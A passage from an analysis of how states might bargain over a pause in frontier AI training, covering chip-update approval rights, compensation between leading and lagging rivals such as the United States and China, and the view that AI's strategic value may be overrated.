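Such a state could also ask for a different kind of power in exchange. Under some of the arrangements that Aarne and Petrie describe, AI chips would need regular updates to their rules, and every state in a small group would have to approve each update. A state in that group could withhold approval until the others paid what they owed. India won a weaker form of this power in 1990, when the ozone treaty began to require the approval of a majority of developing countries for new limits. But any member of the group could also disrupt the whole system by withholding approval over an unrelated dispute.

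The leading rivals are in a different position because no outsider can offer them enough. Finke puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In the model, the state that is behind has the most to gain from a pause. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth only 0.27 to the other state, which has a 20 per cent chance. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state behind could therefore offer the leader concessions. China might concede something on trade, for example, but judging by Fearon's model, it would be much less willing to give up anything that weakened it in later talks. As China caught up, the United States would need less persuading and China would need more.

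### If leaders overrate AI

Some researchers think AI's strategic value is overstated. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained more from spreading earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies than from inventing them first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. If these researchers are right, a lead of several months would be worth little, and a country that stopped training frontier models could stay strong by making good use of permitted ones.

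A leader would then need little or no payment to hold back. If V were 1.1, a leader that had a 90 per cent chance of winning and put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent would value racing at 0.94 and would join without payment. If it saw no risk of catastrophe, the figure would be 0.99. The argument is weaker for military and cyber uses, where a small group of specialists can exploit a new model without waiting for the rest of the economy.

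Negotiators would also have to account for what governments believe about AI. A president who thinks the winner of the AI race will dominate the century will demand compensation for giving up that dominance, even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.
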